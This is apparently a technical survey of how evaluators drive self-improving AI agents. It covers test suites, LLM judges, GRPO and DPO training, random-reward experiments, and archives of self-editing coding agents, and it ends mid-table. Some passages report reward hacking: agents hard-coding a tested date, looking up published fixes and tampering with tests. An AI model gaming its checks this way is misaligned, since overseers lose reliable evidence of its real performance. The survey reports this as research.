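# Evaluators as the source of learning signal in self-improving AI agents

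## The improvement loop and the evaluator's place in it

A self-improving AI agent is a computer system that uses the results of its work to change itself so that it does later work better. Most current examples consist of a large language model and a harness, which is everything else that shapes the system's behaviour: prompts, tools, memory, stored skills and the code that controls what happens next. Self-improvement can change either the model or the harness. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the agent at time t as a pair (θ_t, Σ_t), where θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and Σ is the harness, which they call the scaffold.

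The agent keeps or discards changes based on an evaluator's output. An evaluator is any procedure that scores, ranks or criticises what the agent did, and it can be carried out by a test suite, a proof checker, another language model or a person. The agent cannot learn from anything the evaluator does not detect.

### The loop

For example, an agent that repairs software bugs receives a program's source code and a user's complaint, such as that a calendar function crashes on 29 February, and returns a patch. Another agent, which writes research reports, receives a question, such as whether a city should ban wood stoves, searches the web and returns ten pages with citations.

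Both agents can improve by the same cycle. The agent attempts some tasks, where an attempt is one complete run on one task. The evaluator scores the attempts. An update rule, the procedure that turns the evaluator's output into a lasting change, then alters the agent, which tries again on the same tasks or new ones. For the bug agent, the evaluator might run the program's tests on each patch. The update rule might adjust the weights to make the steps behind passing patches more likely, or write a line about leap years into the agent's memory. Some update rules first produce a candidate, a proposed new version of the agent or one part of it, which replaces the old version only if the evaluator scores it well.

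Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, put the cycle in one line:

Π_{j+1} = f(Π_j, τ_j, r_j)

Here Π_j is the agent that faces task j, τ_j its attempt, r_j the feedback and f the update rule. The designer wants an f that maximizes the sum of U(Π_j, T_j) over all tasks, where U measures the agent's performance on task T_j. However, f receives only r, never U. The definition also lets the designer derive U from r, and then a single error in the feedback distorts both the learning and the measure of its success. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) defines the best agent more directly, as the one with the highest value of an evaluation function, and its loop ends when performance reaches a set threshold or stops changing.

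A change counts as self-improvement only if it outlasts the task. An agent that reads an error message and corrects its patch has adapted, but the correction is lost with that run's working notes. Gao and colleagues therefore require a persistent effect on behaviour. In practice, one piece of feedback often both guides the revision of the current answer and enters the memory that shapes later answers. *Verifier–Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mistaken judgment therefore harms the current task and can then persist through later ones.

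A task is verifiable if a fixed procedure can check its result by running tests, comparing the result with an exact answer or passing it to a proof checker. Bug repair is one such task, and the procedure for checking it often comes from the project's own history. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team explains how it makes bug-repair tasks from code on GitHub. Its pipeline splits an accepted change into the fix and the accompanying tests, and restores the program to its broken state. The resulting evaluator counts as valid only if it fails the broken program and passes the repaired one.

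Report writing is an open-ended task, meaning that many different reports would be acceptable and no fixed procedure determines which ones are good. The usual substitute for such a procedure is a judge, a language model that serves as the evaluator. The judge often works from a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, sometimes with weights. A judge cannot supply ground truth, which is an authoritative verdict on the attempt that doesn't depend on the agent or the evaluator.

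The line between the two kinds of task is not fixed. Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that preparation makes some tasks easier to check: an answer key makes a competition mathematics problem trivial to mark, and thorough tests make code easy to check. Reports also have checkable parts, since a short program can confirm that a cited page exists, though not that the report represents it fairly. Conversely, some software is open-ended, since a web page can run without errors and still look terrible.

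### Forms and uses of the signal

Evaluators differ in what they return. The same four forms turn up for both agents, as these invented examples show:

| Form of signal | Bug-repair agent | Report-writing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | All tests pass | Every cited page exists |
| Number | 46 of 50 tests pass | 71 points out of 100 on a rubric |
| Preference | Patch A is cleaner than patch B | Report A answers the question better than report B |
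| Written criticism | An error trace that names the failing line | A note that the section on costs has no sources |

A pass or a fail is enough to accept or reject a change, but ranking several candidates requires numerical scores or a series of preferences. In weight training, the score determines how much each attempt changes the weights and in which direction. Only criticism identifies what the agent should repair, so it suits changes to prompts and memory, which are also text. One evaluator can do several of these jobs. In the method of Xu and colleagues, an evaluator scores a draft on each criterion, picks the weakest criterion, gives an instruction for one repair, and then scores the revision. The agent returns the revision only if it outscores the draft by a set margin, and only then can the repair add anything to memory.

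One evaluator can be better than another at picking the best attempt but worse at selecting a set of good ones. The Qwen team tested evaluators on 104 tasks that each ask for an entire software project from a written description. For each task, the team collected up to four attempts by different models, scored them with the original project's tests, and had several language models evaluate them without those tests. Qwen 3.7 Plus identified the best attempt in 67.3% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 54.5%. But the attempts that DeepSeek rated 8 or higher had an average test score of 0.611, compared with 0.595 for those that Qwen rated 8 or higher. That gap is small, and Qwen's accuracy varied by about ten points between runs, so the result is only weak evidence of a general pattern.

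The reasoning behind it is still sound. Someone who filters a large pool of attempts for training data can discard good ones, as long as few bad ones remain. With a small pool, discarding good attempts may leave too little data. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the scores of its own attempts, needs an evaluator that ranks the attempts correctly and leaves enough distance between their scores. An evaluator that gives everything a low score can halt the model's learning even if it is right about every flaw, because the scores no longer distinguish one attempt from another.

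### False passes and false fails

A false pass, which technical papers mostly call a false positive, is a bad attempt that the evaluator accepts. For example, the bug agent might make the calendar return a fixed value for 29 February 2028, the one date in the tests. The tests would pass, but the calendar would still break in 2032. A false fail, or false negative, is a good attempt that the evaluator rejects. For example, the agent might fix the fault properly but word an error message differently from the original programmer, when the tests require the original wording. The Qwen team found tests that required a typographical error as the expected output.

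Evaluators that people regard as objective can produce many false fails without anyone noticing. SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with tests, was for some time a standard measure of coding agents. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the collection, chosen because models often failed those problems. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject working solutions. This rate cannot be extrapolated to the rest of the collection, but the faulty problems found in the audit alone make up at least 16% of the whole. OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that endorsement after finding roughly 30% of its tasks flawed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

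False passes and false fails do different damage. A false pass teaches the agent the fault, as when a judge accepts a fluent report with an invented source and the update rule stores the report as an example to follow. A false fail at best wastes a good attempt, and in weight training it can also push the agent away from correct behaviour.

### From proof to measured scores

Long before language models, designers of self-improving programs had to choose an evaluator. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983, could modify its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues, following a criticism that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made in 1987, attribute much of EURISKO's success to its human user, who acted as the evaluator by interpreting the output and pruning unproductive rules by hand.

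Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed to put mathematical proof in that person's place. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its environment and a second program that searches for proofs. The search runs through pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite of the machine's code and a proof, until it finds a proof that making the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone. Utility here is the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

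u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

The proof starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the rewards and the machine's initial code. Once the machine finds the proof, it carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. The rule takes later rewrites into account, because a rewrite has to beat leaving the code alone, and that alternative includes the option of searching further and finding a better rewrite.

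A Gödel machine must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove. Some may be unprovable in principle, because Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Others would take more time or memory to prove than the machine has. So long as its axioms are true, the machine never makes a false pass, but it does make false fails, probably in enormous numbers. The guarantee against false passes also covers only the utility function as written. If the reward axioms misdescribe what the designer wants, the proofs will be valid but the machine will improve at the wrong thing.

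Today's systems replace the proof with a score. The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) lets versions of a coding agent edit their own code. It requires experimental evidence that a new version performs better, where Schmidhuber required a proof. This allows useful changes that nobody could prove useful, but it also makes false passes possible again, since a version can score well on the tasks in the experiment and be no better in general.

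### When the evaluator is the limiting part

A small formula from Xu and colleagues helps to show when a better evaluator would speed up improvement and when it would not. Consider an agent that produces two versions of an answer and an evaluator that picks one. Let q be the share of such pairs in which exactly one version is adequate. Let p be the probability that the evaluator picks the adequate version from such a pair, and let J = 2p − 1, so that guessing gives J = 0 and perfect choice gives J = 1. Exchanging an old evaluator for a new one changes the expected share of adequate answers by

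(q / 2) × (J_new − J_old)

Suppose q is the share of cases in which the agent's attempts differ in quality. If q is 0.4 and the new evaluator picks the better attempt three times in four, where the old one was right half the time, the gain is ten percentage points. If q is zero, no evaluator can help, because there is never a better attempt to pick. The evaluator limits improvement when the agent already produces better and worse attempts but nothing in the loop can tell them apart.

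How often this happens varies by field. According to the survey by Ren and colleagues, software engineering offers definite pass or fail outcomes and games offer wins and losses, but evaluation in scientific research is expensive and noisy, and an apparent improvement may only exploit a weak stand-in for quality. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts feedback quality and independent validation among the field's central constraints. Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the more easily a proposed solution can be checked, the more easily developers can train AI to do the task. His evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has so far solved them. He also notes that hard-to-check benchmarks would struggle to become popular. This weakens his evidence because it leaves few hard-to-check tasks for comparison.

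### Whether checking is easier than producing

Much of the optimism about self-improvement rests on the old intuition that it is easier to recognise a good solution than to find one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces this intuition to psychology, which distinguishes recognising something from recalling it unaided, and to computer science, which distinguishes checking a solution from finding one, as in the P versus NP question. If the intuition holds for language models, a model can mark its own work and learn from the marks. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) treats the gap between a model's ability to check solutions and its ability to find them as what drives self-improvement, with progress slowing as the gap shrinks.

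Wei's examples show that the time needed to check an answer, compared with the time needed to produce it, varies by task. A finished sudoku takes moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, which makes the report-writing agent hard to evaluate.

In June 2026 the Qwen team claimed in *The Verification Horizon* that the relation is now reversing for coding agents as well. The team argues that models have become good at generating complex solutions, and that checking them reliably has become the harder problem. One reason is that people's intentions are incomplete, and people often discover what they wanted only when a result violates it. The other is that training makes this worse, because an agent under pressure to raise its score finds cases where the score and the intention diverge.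 The team also cites Rice's theorem, by which no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. This is weaker support, because an evaluator does not have to handle every possible program and can send back any patch too convoluted to check.

Others still hold that checking is easier than producing, at least for reasoning. According to *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model that solves a problem must discover a coherent chain of deductions, while a model that checks the solution need only confirm that the chain is valid. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model only to check solutions improved the solutions it produced, but training it to produce better solutions did not make it better at checking its own, even on the same task.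 A model's ability to solve problems can therefore improve faster than its ability to check solutions when developers train only the former.

The two camps are partly talking about different things. The rules of sudoku, or of a deduction, completely define a correct solution, but a bug report doesn't completely define a correct fix. Checking a patch against its tests is still easy, but the Qwen team finds it hard to check whether the patch does what the user meant. Their experiments compare evaluators with each other, not the effort of checking with the effort of producing, so the word "reversing" rests more on engineering experience than on measurement. The narrower claim, that evaluators now hold coding agents back, has better support. Even Claude Opus 4.7, the best model in the team's comparison, failed about 30% of the time to pick the best software project from a set of at most four.

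The team derives three requirements for an evaluator from this diagnosis. Scalability means that it can produce its signal with few resources at the volume training requires. Faithfulness is the share of the user's real intention that the signal reflects. Robustness means that the judgments stay faithful on unusual inputs and under optimisation, when an improving agent is in effect searching for the evaluator's mistakes. In the team's view, most existing evaluators meet only two of these requirements. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover only a small part of the user's intention: they can establish that the calendar no longer crashes, but not whether the next programmer will understand the patch. A judge is scalable and can consider everything the user requested, but a stronger agent can learn to exploit it. Human experts are faithful and robust, but there are far too few of them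 to read every report an agent writes in training.

Calling even tests "fairly robust" needs a caveat, because the team caught its own agents looking up published fixes and tampering with the tests. Robustness is also the one requirement with no counterpart in Wei's list of what makes a task trainable: agreement on what is good, fast checking, checking many solutions at once, low noise and graded scores. By low noise, he means that the verdict correlates closely with the quality of the solution. A correlation measured on the current agent's attempts can fail once the agent has trained against the evaluator, because training changes which attempts it makes.

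## How scores change a model's weights

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its weights determine how probable each possible next token is. Training on an evaluator's scores changes the weights so that some past attempts become more probable and others less. Fine-tuning on successes, policy-gradient training and preference optimisation all do this, but they need different things from the evaluator.

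### Training on attempts that passed

The simplest update rule throws away failed attempts and trains the model to reproduce the rest. STaR, a method from 2022, applied this rule to reasoning. The model writes out solutions to problems with known answers. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), STaR keeps the successful rationales and trains the model on them. The improved model then tries again.

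Under this rule, the evaluator only has to pass or fail each attempt, or score it so that the developer can apply a cut-off. For long software projects, the Qwen team had an agent inspect the finished code. *The Verification Horizon* reports that training data filtered this way worked better than the same amount of randomly chosen data.

However, failed attempts contribute nothing, and easy tasks dominate the data. If the model attempts each task eight times, a task it solves 90% of the time supplies about seven examples, while a task it solves 10% of the time supplies about one.

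### Policy gradients and the group-relative rule

Policy-gradient training aims directly at the average score. Let π_θ(y | x) be the probability that a model with weights θ produces attempt y at task x, and let r(x, y) be the evaluator's score. The rule takes small steps in the direction that raises the expected score J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] fastest, which is

∇J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

When scores are 1 or 0, failed attempts add nothing to this average, and the first step points in the same direction as fine-tuning on the successes. Failures affect the update once the rule subtracts a typical score from r, because attempts that score below the typical score then get a negative multiplier.

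Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, takes the typical score from other attempts at the same task. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, set out the rule in full. The current model makes G attempts at a task, the evaluator scores them r_1 to r_G, and each attempt gets an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

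Training then raises

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_i Σ_t min( ρ_{i,t} A_i , clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) ]

Here ρ_{i,t} is the new probability of token t in attempt i, divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. The clip limits how much one update can change the model. With ε = 0.2, a common setting, raising the probability of a token in a good attempt stops improving the objective once the token is 20% more probable than before. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

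If the bug agent makes eight attempts at the calendar fault and two pass, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each pass gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. If only one attempt passes, it gets +2.65, so the rule reinforces rare successes most strongly.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the scores. If a judge gives six reports 70 points and two reports 71, the advantages are again −0.58 and +1.73, even though the one-point difference may be noise.

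The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same score. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work through the case in which all attempts fail. Every r_i is 0, so the mean and every numerator are also 0, and a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Every advantage is therefore 0, and the task adds nothing to the gradient. The same happens when all attempts pass. An evaluator therefore provides a learning signal only when it gives different scores to attempts at the same task. With groups of eight attempts, a task that the model solves a quarter of the time produces both passes and failures in 90% of groups, compared with about 8% for a task that it solves once in a hundred attempts.

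When every attempt at a task fails, the task may be flawed rather than hard. The Qwen team found that unclear instructions, or tests that didn't match the instructions, were much more common among tasks that no attempt had solved.

### Pairs of better and worse attempts

Some evaluators can tell which of two reports is better but cannot give either a meaningful score. Preference optimisation learns from such comparisons. In its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, each training example consists of a task x, a better attempt y_w and a worse attempt y_l. Training minimises

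−log σ( β [ log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

where π_ref is the model before training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to π_ref. The expression falls as the better attempt gains probability relative to the worse one. Once the gap is wide, the pair has little further effect.

The evaluator only has to rank the two attempts. A developer can also build pairs from test results by matching a passing patch with a failing one. A pair doesn't show whether either attempt is good, so if both attempts are reports that cite invented sources, the rule still pushes the model towards the better-written one. Since only the gap between the attempts matters, the expression can fall while both become less probable, as long as the worse one's probability falls faster.

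DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, so the model doesn't try anything new during training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which DPO tended to concentrate probability on responses the model already favoured.

### One verdict or a score for each step

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Suppose the bug agent takes 60 actions. It deletes a necessary check at action 12, restores it at action 40 and repairs the fault at action 55. If the tests pass, GRPO makes the deletion more probable along with the repair. If the agent finds the fault but mistypes the last edit, GRPO makes all the sound work before that edit less probable. Over many attempts such errors tend to average out, because useful actions turn up more often in attempts that pass. But running many attempts takes the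 most compute on long tasks. Longer reasoning also makes successes rarer, as *VAPO* (2025) points out, so most of the scores may be zeros.

A correct result is also weak evidence that the steps behind it were sound. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that a model trained on final answers may write reasoning that nobody can check or that plays no part in producing the answer. Adding rewards for reasoning that can be checked and that contributes to the answer improved the reasoning without reducing accuracy. These rewards did not reliably help where the model almost never solved the task, because they carry no information about how to solve it.

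The alternative is an evaluator that scores intermediate steps, often called a process reward model. Clay and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on one problem from the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, solved it in 3.9% of attempts. Training on the final answer alone raised this to 10.2%, while training with a judge that gave partial credit for five parts of the solution raised it to 92.2%. The conditions were close to ideal for step scores, because the model was trained and tested on the same problem and the researchers already knew the parts of the solution, which nobody knows for a bug that hasn't been fixed.

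Partial credit can also reward the wrong thing. In a second experiment, models were trained to produce a particular film quotation. One model started at about 0.5%. Training with pass-or-fail scores raised this to 10%, and training with a score for closeness in spelling raised it to nearly 50%. But a model that already knew the quotation ended up less exact when trained with the closeness score than with pass-or-fail scores, probably because near misses also scored well.

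### New abilities or more reliable ones

Policy-gradient training reweights attempts the model itself produced, so researchers disagree about whether it can give the model new abilities. The dispute is mostly about verifiable tasks.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training on checkable rewards. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. They tested mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using models of up to 32 billion weights, mostly from the Qwen family. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the original models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-weight model scored about nine points higher at k = 128. In one training run, first-try accuracy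 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. A model that had learned from a stronger model's solutions scored higher than the model it started from at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that training on checkable rewards makes a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already reach, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a problem as solved only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and on that measure it finds gains from training at every k. However, lucky guesses cannot explain all of the earlier result. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the 25 hardest school word problems that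 it had answered, and found sound reasoning for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess rarely passes a full set of tests.

Results from 2026 don't fully support either side. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model of about a billion weights through 13 training checkpoints on school word problems. First-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the knowledge was already in the model. The high starting pass@256 supports them, but the range of problems their model could solve grew slightly, whereas Yue and colleagues saw it shrink. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a test on 30 problems with 64 attempts each. The model solved 20 before training and 19 afterwards, and the 19 included none of the ten it had failed before. A planned longer run was cancelled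 because of this result, though 30 problems are few. The test also didn't cover ProRL, a 2025 recipe with longer training and more varied tasks, whose developers report that it does expand what a model can solve.

Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, Cai and colleagues found that ordinary training changed pass@256 by −0.5 points on average, but individual results varied widely in both directions. Qwen3-8B rose from 12.2% to 36.7% on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, while a model from Meta's Llama family fell from 73.6% to 55.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Their method raised the average by 9.8 points. However, it trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near or beyond the model's limit before each round of reinforcement learning, so part of the gain may come from those solutions.

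*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that are inactive in the early checkpoints and active by the end of training. This supports the view that training adds something to the model, but it doesn't show that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that the question can't be answered without specifying what the model can already do, and this accounts for much of the conflict. In its experiments, rewards for outcomes improved only checkpoints that already reached some full solutions; mastering the individual steps was not enough. Examples of how to combine the steps produced the first successes, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains. The film-quotation experiment points to the same threshold. A model that produced the quotation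 in 3.5% of attempts reached 99.9% with pass-or-fail scores, while one that never produced it stayed at zero.

Clay and colleagues argue that step scores remove this limit and can teach behaviour that was practically absent. Their figures for the AIME problem support a weaker claim. The model that reached 92.2% had already solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts, so 256 attempts (pass@256) would almost certainly include a correct answer. A version they had trained never to give the right answer stayed at 0% even with step scores, although its partial credit rose to about 0.6.

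A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so whether an ability is "new" depends on how many attempts the agent gets. In practice, the training budget sets that number. An agent that makes eight attempts per task is very unlikely to find a solution that appears once in ten thousand attempts, unless partial credit or a teacher's example makes that solution more likely.

### Gains from random rewards

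In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (June 2025) showed that some models improve even when the scores carry no information, contrary to an assumption in the dispute over abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with GRPO and replaced the correct reward with weaker or meaningless ones. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before training.

| Attempts that score 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
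|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those that match the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Those that match a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Those with an answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A reward of zero for every attempt changed nothing, as the group-relative rule predicts. The gains from random and wrong rewards mostly did not appear in Llama models or in OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The gains also shrank on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models. Every reward except the correct one changed the Qwen model's score on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

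Shao and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the model's tendency to write Python code. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code, and those solutions were more often right. Random rewards raised the share above 90%. Forcing each answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. Random scores cannot favour code by themselves, since the expected advantage of every attempt is zero. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the increase in code use to the clip. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.50 can rise by 0.10 before the clip takes effect, but a token with probability 0.01 can rise by only 0.002, so the clip favours what the model already tends to write.

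Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a newer benchmark, it reproduced none. When they trained it on freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards brought steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) adds internal evidence that the model was recalling answers. Under meaningless rewards, it became better at predicting answer tokens but worse at predicting question tokens.

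Chen and colleagues reject both explanations. In their runs, the clip affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the Qwen model often improved without it, whereas Shao and colleagues had found no dependable gain after removing it. A Llama model trained on a stronger model's output also improved, from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of random rewards, before its training collapsed. Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because they make fewer wrong attempts that random rewards could reinforce. The Llama result does not rule out memorised answers, because they also report signs that both its base model and the stronger model had been trained on MATH-500 problems.

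The effect of random rewards also depends on the training tasks. Clay and colleagues found that random rewards helped the Qwen model when it trained on 100 mathematics problems, but helped little or did some harm when it trained on 10,000 varied prompts. An OLMo model trained on 100 mathematics problems fell from 86% to about 32% on school word problems. They argue that, on a narrow set of tasks, noise entrenches whatever the model already tends to do, right or wrong.

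In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained successive checkpoints of a single OLMo model on synthetic arithmetic, which makes it hard to attribute all the gains to memorised answers. At the end of general pretraining, correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points and random rewards added 4.3. Soon after the model moved to more selective, task-focused data, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points, mainly because four of eight runs reached 59% or more. The effect of random rewards was erratic, with average changes ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points across twelve checkpoints from this later stage.

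Mao and colleagues also prove that a reward drawn independently of the attempt carries no information about which attempts are correct. Some of the useful information came from the prompt. When they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one checkpoint still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the cause of such gains as an open question because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

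A gain after training does not show that the evaluator's information produced it. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the model gained 21.4 points when trained on random scores. Training on correct answers added 7.7 points to that, which is the best estimate of what the correct answers contributed. To credit an evaluator with a gain, a developer needs a second run with the same model, tasks and number of updates but random scores. Because such runs vary so much, the comparison needs several repeats, preferably on more than one family of models and on problems newer than any of the models.

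## How scores select prompts, memories and agent code

Many developers cannot train the model they use, because the company that owns it sells access without releasing the weights. They can still change the harness. A proposer, usually a language model, writes candidates, such as a new prompt or a rewritten tool. A selection rule then keeps or discards each candidate based on the evaluator's scores.

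In weight training, the score raises or lowers the probability of each token in an attempt, but a selection rule can only keep a candidate, drop it or build on it more often. If a candidate combines a useful change with a harmful one, the score cannot separate them. The results therefore depend heavily on what the proposer writes.

*Self-Harness* (2026) describes a simple version of this process. The model attempts tasks, reads the records of its attempts and proposes limited edits to its own harness. For example, one starting harness let the agent stop without writing the required answer file, and an edited version made it write and check the file. An edit is kept only if performance does not fall on either the tasks that prompted it or a second set. The model's reasons for expecting an edit to work do not affect the decision. Pass rates rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark,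 but the second set is not an independent measure of the gain because it helps to select the edits. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) also cites a study in which evolved harnesses did no better than using more computation on each task.

The proposer and the agent can be the same model if that model writes code well. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) notes that a small or specialised agent needs an outside model to edit its harness.

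### An archive of coding agents

The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* applies selection to an agent's whole program. It starts with one coding agent, built on a fixed model, with tools for running commands and editing files. In each iteration, it picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

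Agents with low scores stay in the archive but are less likely to become parents. An agent's chance of being selected rises with its score, falls with the number of working children it already has, and never reaches zero. In one run, the line leading to the best agent included two agents, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents, so a rule that kept only immediate improvements would have ended that line.

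Because evaluation is expensive, the system tests promising agents on more tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, whose faulty tests OpenAI later criticised, each agent first attempts 10 tasks. Those that can still edit code attempt 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Those 50 tasks had also guided the search. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain nearly a third smaller. Some shrinkage is normal when an agent is selected for having the highest of many noisy scores.

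The remaining gain seems to be real. The agents had acquired tools for viewing selected lines of a file and replacing exact strings, and a routine that makes several attempts and has a model choose the best. These changes also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search. It solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks with the original harness and 59.5% with the evolved one. Transfer between benchmarks was less consistent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench doubled the starting score on Polyglot, but the one evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

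Two reduced versions of the system did worse. When the original agent wrote all the modifications, progress soon slowed. When each new agent replaced the last instead of joining an archive, one bad change made later improvements harder. But a single SWE-bench run of the full system took about two weeks.

### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that an agent that codes better will also improve itself better. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. For each agent in a finished search, they compared the score used to select parents with the best score among the agent's descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.444 for SICA, another system in which coding agents edit their own code. A high-scoring agent can therefore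 have worse descendants than a mediocre one.

Their Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges a potential parent by its whole subtree, meaning the agent itself, its children, their children and so on. Let S be the number of task attempts that passed across the subtree and F the number that failed. The agent's estimated clade metaproductivity is

CMP = S / (S + F)

where "clade" is the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants pass 9 of 30, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 21 of 30. A has the better score of its own, but its CMP is 15/40, or 0.375, against 25/40, or 0.625, for B. The search is more likely to build on B.

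Pooling also gives a steadier estimate, because it draws on more attempts than any one agent has made. In the same comparison with the best descendant, CMP reached a correlation of 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot. To avoid circularity, Wang and colleagues excluded the branch containing the best descendant from the estimate.

The search uses Thompson sampling to choose which agent to expand. It draws a random value for each agent from a distribution centred near that agent's CMP, then expands the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wider when the agent's subtree has fewer results, so a little-tested agent is sometimes expanded even when another has a higher CMP. The draws become less random as the budget runs out.

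The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates creating agents from testing them. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives each new agent a batch of tasks and runs them all, even if the agent fails the early ones. The Huxley-Gödel Machine assigns one task at a time and favours agents that have done well so far. After N evaluations, it creates a new agent only if the number of existing agents is at most N^0.6. After 800 evaluations, it has about 55 agents, averaging about 15 evaluations each.

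Wang and colleagues gave all three systems the same starting agent and a limit of 800 evaluations:

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
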